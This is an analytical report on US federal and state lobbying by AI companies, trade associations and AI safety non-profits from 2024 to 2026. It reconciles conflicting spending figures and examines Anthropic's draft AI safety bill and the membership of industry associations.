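Issue One puts Alphabet's second-quarter lobbying spending at $5.3 million, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google. Issue One's Microsoft figure is also about $0.3 million higher than Axios'. Issue One presumably added subsidiaries that file their own reports, such as Alphabet's self-driving car company Waymo, which is legitimate and doesn't count any money twice. Outside firms' fees can't explain the difference, because Issue One's figure for Anthropic exactly matches the company's in-house report.

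The set leaves out Amazon, which would have added almost $9 million to the half-year total, but includes two trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice. Some of their $500,000 for the second quarter may also appear in the companies' own reports as dues, but the amount is too small to matter much.

### Why POGO's figure is higher

POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' totals for that quarter in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.42 million. The difference of about $1.7 million is too large to be a rounding error.

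POGO's comparison with the previous year has the same problem. A 61 percent increase implies $4.66 million for the third quarter of 2025, but the three companies reported $3.82 million between them.

The most likely explanation is that POGO added the outside firms' reports to the in-house totals, which already include those fees. The amounts roughly fit this explanation. By Oprysko's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and any fees Nvidia paid would be additional.

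POGO's long-run total points the same way. It puts the three companies at about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it from 2026, which leaves about $18.5 million for 2024 and 2025. The in-house totals for those two years come to about $14.3 million, so the excess is a little over $4 million. Outside firms reported about $1.9 million from OpenAI up to the end of 2025, by Ithildin's count, and about $1 million from Anthropic, by Legis1's. That would leave just over $1 million for Nvidia's firms, which is plausible. (POGO's "roughly half" is too loose for a closer check.)

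The fit is weaker for the second quarter of 2026, when outside fees would have to total $1.7 million, about twice what Anthropic and OpenAI paid in the first quarter. Nvidia's fees may account for some of that, and Anthropic had reason to hire more help. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June, that its models went offline, and that it had to negotiate in a hurry.

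Companies can also amend their reports after journalists have added them up, but OpenAI's amendment for the second quarter of 2024 seems to have changed its half-year total by only about $20,000. Double counting therefore remains the best explanation, though the evidence for it is arithmetic rather than a description of POGO's method.

If outside fees inflated the third-quarter figure by 38 percent, as they did the second-quarter figure, the three companies actually spent about $5.4 million. Outside fees inflated the figure for the third quarter of 2025 by only 22 percent, so on that assumption actual spending rose by about 42 percent over the year instead of 61 percent.

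Ithildin also adds the fees of three outside firms to the $5.01 million from OpenAI's in-house reports, which brings its figure for the company's spending up to the end of 2025 to $6.95 million. The correct figure is $5.01 million. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, while Axios' totals imply about $0.8 million. Outside fees probably explain that gap too.

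Readers can also undercount a company's spending. Congress.wiki's page for "Anthropic, PBC" shows only $240,000 because it covers reports by one outside firm, Aquia Group. The company files its own reports under the name "Anthropic", so a search for the full legal name can miss most of its spending.

### What the subject lines name

OpenAI's filings give few details about its lobbying. In the U.S. Senate copy of its report for the last quarter of 2025, the entry under the computer industry code lists "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and names no bill. Axios' summaries of the next two reports list much the same subjects, with privacy added.

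According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI backed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and worked on it with the White House. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days to check a model for cybersecurity risks before release. Few federal measures that year came closer to a frontier AI safety rule. Any of OpenAI's work on the order that counted as lobbying could fit under "artificial intelligence" or "cybersecurity" in a filing, but neither term would identify the order.

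Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 has 25 entries under the computer industry code, up from 16 in the first. Judging by their titles and the company's notes, the twelve numbered bills break down roughly as follows:

- Three concern chips and export controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.
- Three concern defense and intelligence, including the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act.
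- Three concern jobs and the economy, including the Workforce Transparency Act.
- Two, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, also appear on the consumer safety page.
- One concerns threats to critical infrastructure.

Judging by their titles, which can mislead, none of the twelve appears to be a bill that would require developers to test frontier models or publish safety plans. The AI National Security Safeguards Act, which Anthropic lists without a number, might come closer. The only other entries that might cover such a bill are general. One is the entry on AI legislation, regulations and standards, which also appeared in the first quarter. The other is new and reads only "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight".

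A separate entry on procurement also mentions supply chain risk and "Acceptable Use Policy". The context for this entry is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings. Axios described acceptable use as the central issue in that dispute. Much of the rise in Anthropic's lobbying may therefore reflect its own conflicts with the government rather than its work on safety legislation.

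Even an entry that sounds specific can be ambiguous. Anthropic has listed export controls in its filings since at least 2025, when the entries concerned the sale of American chips abroad. By the end of June 2026, the company was itself under export controls. Its entry "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" could therefore refer to a request to tighten the controls on chips, a request to lift the controls on Anthropic, or both.

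Preemption does not appear in Anthropic's second-quarter report. On 10 June, Anthropic publicly asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. If its lobbyists made that request to Congress before the quarter ended on 30 June, it must fall under the report's general entries. Antitrust is also missing from the report. It seems to be a newer subject, which AI labs raised in the third quarter, according to Gold.

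### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Because the filings don't include companies' positions, people tend to infer them from the spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic is the usual example.

Anthropic set out its public position on the same day in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework proposed giving governments the power to stop or discourage companies from releasing any model that carried a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and basing fines on a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In an accompanying essay, chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks,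 biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

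Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal court for the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

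Safety advocates objected within days. Most compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The fullest critique, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), pointed out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

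Hashim's other main objection was to the court procedure. The judge would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that the judge would not be required to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

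Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. This is the most serious charge, and it is hard to settle. The draft would create a new federal route to such an order, but state legislatures and state courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risks. Whether the public would be less protected depends on how likely states were to use the power to suspend models, and how often Commerce could meet the new test in court.

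The draft's lack of flexibility is easier to judge, since Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic at first defended the text. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called the policies sensible. That claim is hard to reconcile with the framework's wording on blocking, because a significant risk need not be imminent. A model that seemed likely to help someone build a biological weapon within two years might meet the June standard for blocking but not the October one.

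A few days later, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim saw the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that the executive branch had targeted. The events of June make that interpretation plausible, though a company can want a judge to check a government power and still want the government to have that power.

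Cimino is also a registered lobbyist, and he signed both Anthropic reports from the first half of 2026. The company says it had been promoting the framework to lawmakers since June, so the second-quarter report probably covers some of that work. The closest entries in that report are again the general ones on legislation and oversight. A draft bill has no number to cite, and the LDA does not require a filer to attach it. The report covering October lobbying isn't due until 20 January 2027. Under the form's rules, Anthropic could describe the June framework, the October draft and any revised version in the same words.

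## The trade associations and their overlapping members

The companies that file in-house reports also lobby through trade associations. Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* found at least a dozen technology associations active in state capitals, many with the same members. Google and Amazon pay nearly every association described here, so when several groups support or oppose an AI bill, the same companies may be funding them.

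### The main bodies

The US Chamber of Commerce takes members from every industry. TechNet, a network of technology executives founded in 1997, lobbies in Congress and all 50 states and says it now has more than 100 member companies. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 45 AI lobbyists at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in 2025, as many as at Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) often defends large internet companies in court and in legislatures. The Business Software Alliance represents software makers.

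NetChoice is libertarian and frequently sues states over their technology laws. Chamber of Progress, which former Google executive Adam Kovacevich founded in 2020, presents itself as center-left. Kovacevich told Pluribus News that his group, like its rivals, spends a lot of time "fighting adverse bills", but with arguments meant for progressives. It might argue, for example, that a delivery tax is regressive or that a social media law could hurt marginalized communities.

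The Data Center Coalition and the AI Infrastructure Coalition deal with data centers and their power supply. The Data Center Coalition lobbied the White House in 2025. The consulting firm of Richard Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents it at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. The newer AI Infrastructure Coalition has ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and Andreessen Horowitz as members, as well as technology companies, and its co-chairs are former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). Plautz and Snider reported in *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (2025) that the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells backs the coalition. The AI Infrastructure Coalition had not yet appeared in federal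 lobbying filings when Tanglis and O'Grady published their count in early 2026.

Two smaller bodies consist mainly of AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that works on AI safety. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a proven commitment to safety (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). AI Progress, which works on copyright, told the White House that American policy should guard against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI (AI Progress, 2025).

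AI Progress is a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, although all eight of its members are companies. The US Chamber, TechNet, ITI and the Data Center Coalition are 501(c)(6) trade associations, as were CCIA and the Business Software Alliance when Microsoft listed its payments to them in 2014. A group's legal form therefore doesn't reliably show whether it represents businesses. Reported federal lobbying is also a poor measure of a group's reach, because TechNet and NetChoice do much of their work in state capitals.

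### What they say about AI rules

The associations' public arguments on AI regulation are largely about which level of government should regulate. NetChoice (2026) testified against SB 5, a Connecticut AI bill, arguing that it would add to an "unnavigable patchwork" of state laws while the federal government was moving toward a national framework. It asked legislators to pass only the bill's educational provisions. In Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress said lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

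The objection to a patchwork of state laws applies to any state law, however mild, so it is weak evidence of which federal safety rules, if any, an association would accept.

The US Chamber, TechNet, ITI and NetChoice appear on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. CCIA and Chamber of Progress do not. The list also covers Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. Cruz had tried earlier in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

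### Which AI developers belong to which bodies

Most of the large companies publish a yearly list of the groups they support. The table draws on those lists, mostly for 2025, and on the associations' own statements.

| Body | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| TechNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
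| ITI | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCIA | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| NetChoice | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Data Center Coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI Infrastructure Coalition | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

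A "yes" can mean slightly different things. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, including the Swiss embassy and a basketball company. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists every organisation to which its policy office paid $10,000 or more. A group's presence on either list means the company paid it, usually in dues if the group is a trade association.

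A dash is weaker evidence because it means only that these sources don't show a membership. Microsoft lists only dues of $25,000 or more for its 2024 financial year, and Meta calls its list "representative". For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table relies on TechNet's announcements that each had joined, Tanglis and O'Grady's report for the Data Center Coalition, and the member lists of AI Progress and the Frontier Model Forum. Either company could belong to other associations.

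Google and Amazon support all ten bodies in the table, and Meta supports nine. OpenAI and Anthropic support the same four, of which only TechNet lobbies across technology policy as a whole. Nvidia supports the fewest. Its *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) names four American trade associations, but one of them, the National Governors Association, represents governors rather than companies.

The Business Software Alliance is not in the table because none of these recent company lists includes it. Microsoft used to be a large funder of the alliance. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY14* shows that the alliance used more than $1.8 million of the company's payments for lobbying and other non-deductible purposes that year. *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY18* lists only $44,197. In the same year, the Internet Association, which folded in 2021, used $440,150 of Microsoft's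 payments for such purposes. Companies move their money between associations, so a list from 2025 may not describe other years.

Overlapping membership can make support for a position look broader than it is. In September 2025, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and TechNet backed Meta in a case against the state of Washington (*Brief for NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2025). Meta lists itself as a member of three of the four associations.

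The associations see this as a division of labour. Matthew Schruers, who heads CCIA, told Pluribus News there was more than enough work for several organisations, with "a bit of zone defense going on". Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who wrote a book on trade associations, instead described membership as a form of insurance. She said it is cheap for a big company, which can join any number of associations, though there is no "knock-down evidence" that they directly help their members' profits.

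### How the associations set their positions

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress both say their member companies have no vote on the associations' positions. In its National Law Review profile, Chamber of Progress adds that its corporate partners have no veto and that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree".

TechNet gives its members a larger role. Its federal policy committee meets monthly to discuss priority legislation, and it describes its lobbying as advocacy for "member-endorsed positions." That description leaves unclear whether endorsement requires a formal vote, a rough consensus or only the absence of a strong objection. A company like Anthropic might be outvoted under the first rule but could block a position under the last. Senior people from the largest members also help lead the association. TechNet lists Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker,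 and Amazon's chief legal officer, David Zapolsky, on its executive council.

A company without a vote can still influence an association, because it can stop paying. Staff at a small association know which members provide most of the budget and can usually guess what those members want. But not giving companies a vote can help an association keep a broad membership, since no company has to approve a statement it dislikes.

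The voting rules also affect disclosure, because a federal filing has to name a member only if that member both pays for the lobbying and takes an active part in it. A company that sits on a TechNet committee and sets TechNet's legislative priorities might meet that test, while one that pays NetChoice but has no part in its decisions would not. Even when a member meets the test, the filing usually doesn't have to name it if the association publishes a member list that includes it.

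### When a company and its association differ

A company's public position can differ from its trade association's, as OpenAI's did from TechNet's. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI endorsed Illinois' SB 315, an AI safety bill, after dropping its support for another Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI also suggested that SB 315 and the laws California and New York had passed could set the standard for federal law. TechNet, to which OpenAI belongs, had meanwhile endorsed the framework of a senator who wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

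A company could support both SB 315 and the SANDBOX Act without contradicting itself, because SB 315 is a state law on safety and the SANDBOX Act would waive federal regulations. But OpenAI treats state safety laws as a model for Congress, while TechNet has endorsed loosening federal rules.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the company will make its case "in our own name". OpenAI was answering questions about a super PAC and may not have had trade associations in mind. But a literal reading is hard to reconcile with its membership in TechNet, which says it advocates with policymakers "on behalf of our member companies". Anthropic is in a similar position. It also belongs to TechNet, and in June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a rigorous federal law to replace them.

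Google's and Amazon's positions are harder to determine because they said nothing about the Cruz proposals. The Senate committee's list of 25 supporters includes Meta and Microsoft but not Google or Amazon. But by their own disclosures, Google funded at least eight of the 25 in 2025, and Amazon at least nine, including the US Chamber, TechNet, ITI and NetChoice.

Critics say companies use trade associations to take positions they would rather not defend themselves. Accountable Tech's *The Two Faces of Big Tech* accuses Google, Meta and others of "hiding behind a front group" when NetChoice sues to overturn popular laws. Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) quotes Wired magazine's description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members. Campaign for Accountability's *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018) notes that other industries had also used trade associations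 partly to keep their brands away from unpopular positions.

Legislators have described the same thing from the receiving end. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine state representative whose privacy bill failed after business groups fought it, told Pluribus News that she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, because organisations lobbied on their behalf. Amazon's own wording supports her. It says many of the groups it pays "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company". ("Front group" seems wrong for NetChoice as this reference uses the term, since several of its largest backers name it on their public lists.)

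The companies and associations reply that a group with many members can't match every member's view. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each say they may disagree with the groups they belong to. David Edmonson of TechNet said that it helps the industry when its groups are "kind of rowing in the same direction", but that each has its own priorities. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, criticized the groups for all rowing against regulation, though they may brand themselves for Republicans or Democrats.

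Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration is some evidence for the associations' side. Lee (2026) reported in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* that CCIA, ITI and TechNet filed a brief backing Anthropic after the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. NetChoice, which had praised the administration's AI framework in March, made no statement. Google, Meta and Amazon support all four associations, so their dues helped fund both the groups that challenged the White House and the one that stayed quiet. This split would be odd if the big members simply dictated positions, unless they wanted to be on good terms with both sides.

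The two accounts are more compatible than either side allows. A company can benefit from the distance an association provides without controlling it. Denying members a vote increases that distance, because the company can truthfully say it never approved the association's position. A large member publicly opposing its association on a bill that mattered to the company, or leaving over one, would count against the critics. Google's and Amazon's silence on the Cruz proposals is consistent with the critics' account, but it doesn't show whether either company wanted the proposals to succeed.

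### What a company's dues pay for

Accenture, a consulting company, publishes some of the most detailed figures on association dues. Each year it lists the 501(c)(6) associations to which it paid $25,000 or more. Its *Political contributions and lobbying policy* says the company asks each association what share of the money went to lobbying that businesses can't deduct from tax, and publishes any answer it receives.

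For its 2024 financial year, Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* gives these amounts for three of the associations above:

| Association | Dues | Lobbying share | Amount for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | $250,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| TechNet | $130,050 | 30% | $39,015 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | $100,000 | 40% | $40,000 |

Accenture paid ITI two and a half times as much as it paid the US Chamber, yet nearly equal amounts went to lobbying. (The list gives ITI's share as 18 percent, but the dollar figures work out to 17.5.) Across all 43 associations on the list, the company paid about $3.5 million, and about $480,000 of that, or 14 percent, went to lobbying. The rest went to conferences, technical standards, research and other activities. The list leaves out sponsorships and event fees, so Accenture's total payments were probably higher.

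The percentages can also fill gaps in other companies' disclosures. Microsoft gives only a range for its ITI dues, $100,000 to $499,000, but reports exactly $81,375 for the non-deductible part. If ITI gave Microsoft the same 17.5 percent, the dues were $465,000, a round number within the range, which suggests the method works. For the US Chamber, Microsoft's non-deductible $283,500 and a 40 percent share imply dues of about $709,000, also within the published range.

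Adding Accenture's federal lobbying total to ITI's counts up to $43,750 of Accenture's ITI dues twice, because both organizations have to report that money. If ITI passed $10,000 of it to an outside lobbying firm, that $10,000 would appear a third time, as the firm's income.

Adding the full dues to ITI's spending would be a worse mistake. The researcher would count $250,000 from Accenture and then $43,750 of it again from ITI, for a total of $293,750, although at most $43,750 went to lobbying. It is better to leave the association's total unchanged and subtract the lobbying share of dues from each member's total. Few outsiders can do this, because most companies don't publish the share.

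The adjustment can be large for a single company. Accenture reported $1.82 million in federal lobbying expenses for calendar 2024, and the $480,000 could account for up to about a quarter of that. However, the periods don't quite match, and some of the money went to state lobbying, which a federal total may leave out.

The AI companies disclose less. Amazon, Google and Meta together name hundreds of organisations but don't give the amount of any association's dues. Nvidia names its four associations, also without amounts. In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, Nvidia shareholders asked for more disclosure and pointed out that the company doesn't say how much of its payments to associations went to lobbying.

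Members give associations money beyond their dues. TechNet runs political action committees that support candidates. Amazon's statement for 2025 lists $50,000 to TechNet's California committee and $5,000 to TechNet in Illinois, in addition to whatever dues it paid.

### TechNet's 87 percent success rate

TechNet says its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 across the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, and that its position prevailed "87 percent of the time", which would be about 703 wins. The team has eight regional directors and a deputy, which works out to roughly 90 bills each, though contract lobbyists help in some states. The work on many of these bills can't have gone much beyond a letter or a few conversations.

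TechNet does not define "prevailing," which most naturally means that a bill it supported became law or a bill it opposed did not. Most state bills fail regardless of lobbying, so an association that mostly opposes bills will usually prevail by that measure.

The size of this effect depends on two numbers that TechNet doesn't give. Let *f* be the share of bills that TechNet opposed and *p* the share that became law. Assume for simplicity that it supported all the others, and that its lobbying had no effect. Its success rate would then be

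*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*p*.

TechNet's 87 percent score could reflect a great deal of influence or none, as some hypothetical passage rates show. If TechNet had opposed all 808 bills and 13 percent of them had become law, it would have scored 87 percent without changing any outcome. If it had opposed 80 percent and supported the rest, with the same passage rate, it would have scored about 72 percent without any influence, so a score of 87 percent would suggest some. TechNet may also have concentrated on bills that were already advancing. If half of those passed, it would score 50 percent by chance, and 87 percent would be impressive.

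An association's success rate also depends on how it counts amended bills. Josh Lowenthal, a California assemblymember, proposed fines of up to $1 million for social media companies that harm children. Technology groups warned in letters that the companies would have to restrict content heavily or shut out users under 17. The state Senate cut the maximum fine to $250,000 and made the law harder to trigger, and Lowenthal withdrew the bill because he thought it had become too weak. Opponents could fairly call that a win. If the weaker version had passed, an association could have counted it as a win because it secured amendments or as a loss because the bill became law.

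Testing the claim would require TechNet to publish the 808 bills, its position on each when it first got involved, and what happened to the text. A researcher could then compare them with similar bills that TechNet left alone. Even that comparison could mislead, because an association chooses which bills to work on and may favour those where it expects to win.

Pluribus News' reporting suggests a more uneven record for the industry as a whole. After California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, technology lobbyists helped write a different model, and more than a dozen states adopted versions of it. The industry generally failed to stop states from passing social media laws, but NetChoice then persuaded courts to block many of them.

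## The groups that lobby for frontier AI safety rules

Most of the groups that exist mainly to win binding rules on advanced AI are non-profits, and they began lobbying the federal government much later than the older trade associations. Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) registered in March 2024, Encode in March 2025, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which Brendan Steinhauser runs, in October 2025.

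### What they report spending

Six of the groups have totals that allow a rough comparison.

| Group | Legal form | Federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Non-profit | $1.83–2.81 million | April 2024 to about the end of 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy | Non-profit | $532,000 | 2024 to June 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Non-profit | $450,000 or more | Up to March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Social welfare group | $310,000–420,000 | 2025 |
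| AI Policy Network | Not stated | $264,000–349,000 | January to September 2025 |
| Encode | Social welfare group | $140,000 or more | April to June 2025 and three other quarters |

The quarterly reports have no field for tax status, so "non-profit" here could mean a charity or a social welfare group. Where the table gives a range, the higher figure adds outside firms' fees to an in-house total that should already include them.

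ARI is the biggest spender. Legis1 puts its lobbying since April 2024 at $2.81 million and lists $980,000 in fees to three outside firms. If Legis1 counted those fees twice, as it did for Anthropic, ARI spent about $1.83 million, or roughly $260,000 a quarter. That is close to the $230,000 that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported for July to September 2024.

The same problem affects AI Policy Network, a group that wants Congress to prepare for artificial general intelligence. Legis1 reached $349,000 by adding $85,000 from the firm Skyline Capitol to $264,000 from in-house reports. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, about the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, added $110,000 from an outside firm to $310,000 in-house. This is the weakest of the sources, because the site's own automated check could not verify the figure.

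The Center for AI Policy used no outside firm, so Legis1's total for it has no double counting. But the total covers eight filings, and 2024 to mid-2025 has only six quarters, so it may include the report for late 2023. Congress.wiki's figure for the Future of Life Institute covers only reports by the law firm Dentons, so it leaves out any in-house spending. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 for April to June 2025, and Congress.wiki found another $90,000 in fees to an outside firm in three other quarters.

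Together the six groups reported between $3.5 million and $4.7 million, probably closer to the lower figure. This total excludes the Alliance for Secure AI Action, the American Security Fund and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence.

### How that compares with the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025. The six non-profits' $3.5 million is around 40 percent of that, but the two totals don't cover exactly the same period.

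The result is similar for a single quarter. In April to June 2025, Encode and the Center for AI Policy together reported $124,000. ARI, AI Policy Network and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would add about $410,000 if they spent at their average rates for the period. The total of roughly $530,000 is about a third of the $1.54 million that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for those three months.

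The gap used to be smaller. ARI spent $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, more than Anthropic's quarterly average of about $200,000 that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, probably more than ARI had spent in all of 2024 and 2025. The two labs are a small part of the industry. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, over seven times what the six groups reported for the whole period.

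These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, however, and much of the companies' spending may have gone to their other interests. If the two labs spent less than 40 percent of their lobbying money on frontier AI safety rules, the non-profits could have matched or outspent them on that subject. This is uncertain because the non-profits also lobby on other subjects.

ARI and Encode, for example, both lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on removing sexual imagery from the internet.

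Both sides also spend money that doesn't appear in lobbying reports. According to Wikipedia, the charity Alliance for Secure AI ran a six-figure advertising campaign in June 2025, with different messages for different political audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety since 2025. The safety side may even have the larger election budget. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts spending by safety-minded and populist super PACs at $44.4 million by 6 November 2026, against $27.9 million by their opponents. Steinhauser's remark to POGO that "all of the money" opposes regulation therefore doesn't hold for election spending.

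### Which bills they name

The safety groups' filings vary as much as the companies' do. ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024 describes its subject as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", which is about as vague as OpenAI's entries. Only the report's budget page is more specific, and it lists a spending bill rather than a safety bill. According to Legis1, ARI's later filings named the TAKE IT DOWN Act and H.R. 1, the tax-and-spending bill that briefly included the ban on enforcing state AI laws.

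Encode's report for April to June 2025 is more useful. It names H.R. 1 and lists preemption as the group's interest. It also names two provisions of the annual defense bill: a military research programme on AI reliability, and "adding" protections against weapons of mass destruction to some procurement requirements. The word "adding" makes it fairly clear that Encode supported the second provision.

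The longest list of current safety bills appears in a report for April to June 2026 that is probably AI Policy Network's. Its main entry, on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", repeats the wording that Skyline Capitol used for that client. The bills include:

- the AI Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems;
- the VET AI Act, which would set guidelines for outside audits;
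- the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act.

The report also covers federal money for research on controlling AI systems. The seven lobbyists listed in it include two former House members and a former aide to both Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi.

A long list of measures in a lobbying report can include dead bills, though. The American Security Fund is listed in the U.S. Senate database as a non-profit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity. Its lobbying firm's report for early 2026 lists about 25 measures, but most date from the previous Congress and died when it ended in January 2025. The firm apparently carried the old list forward. A search for a current bill's number could therefore match one of these dead bills.

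### Where companies and safety groups overlap

At least four of the bills in the probable AI Policy Network report also appear in Anthropic's report for the same quarter. Three of them, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, concern chips and export controls, and the fourth concerns AI's effect on jobs. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict, so on that subject Anthropic and the safety groups are more likely to be divided from Nvidia than from each other. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which concerns testing, is named in the probable AI Policy Network report but not in Anthropic's, though Anthropic's general entry on AI legislation could cover it.

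Alliances have also shifted from bill to bill. Encode and Anthropic both backed California's SB 53, while OpenAI said it had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. OpenAI later endorsed Illinois' SB 315. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, Encode's Nathan Calvin was one of its angriest critics.

This makes it hard to assign some of the money to a side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic, along with OpenAI and its executives, as part of "Big AI", whose political donations passed $180 million before the midterms. But Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes Anthropic backing super PACs that fought those tied to OpenAI's investors. An "industry" total that includes both companies therefore combines money spent on opposing sides.

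### Who calls the groups fronts

Since the safety groups first registered, critics have accused them of serving wealthy donors. Borderlon's article cites critics who saw the 2023 registrations as a "well-funded smokescreen" to head off regulation and competition. The Bull Moose Project later published a report on a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker associated with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, similarly complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

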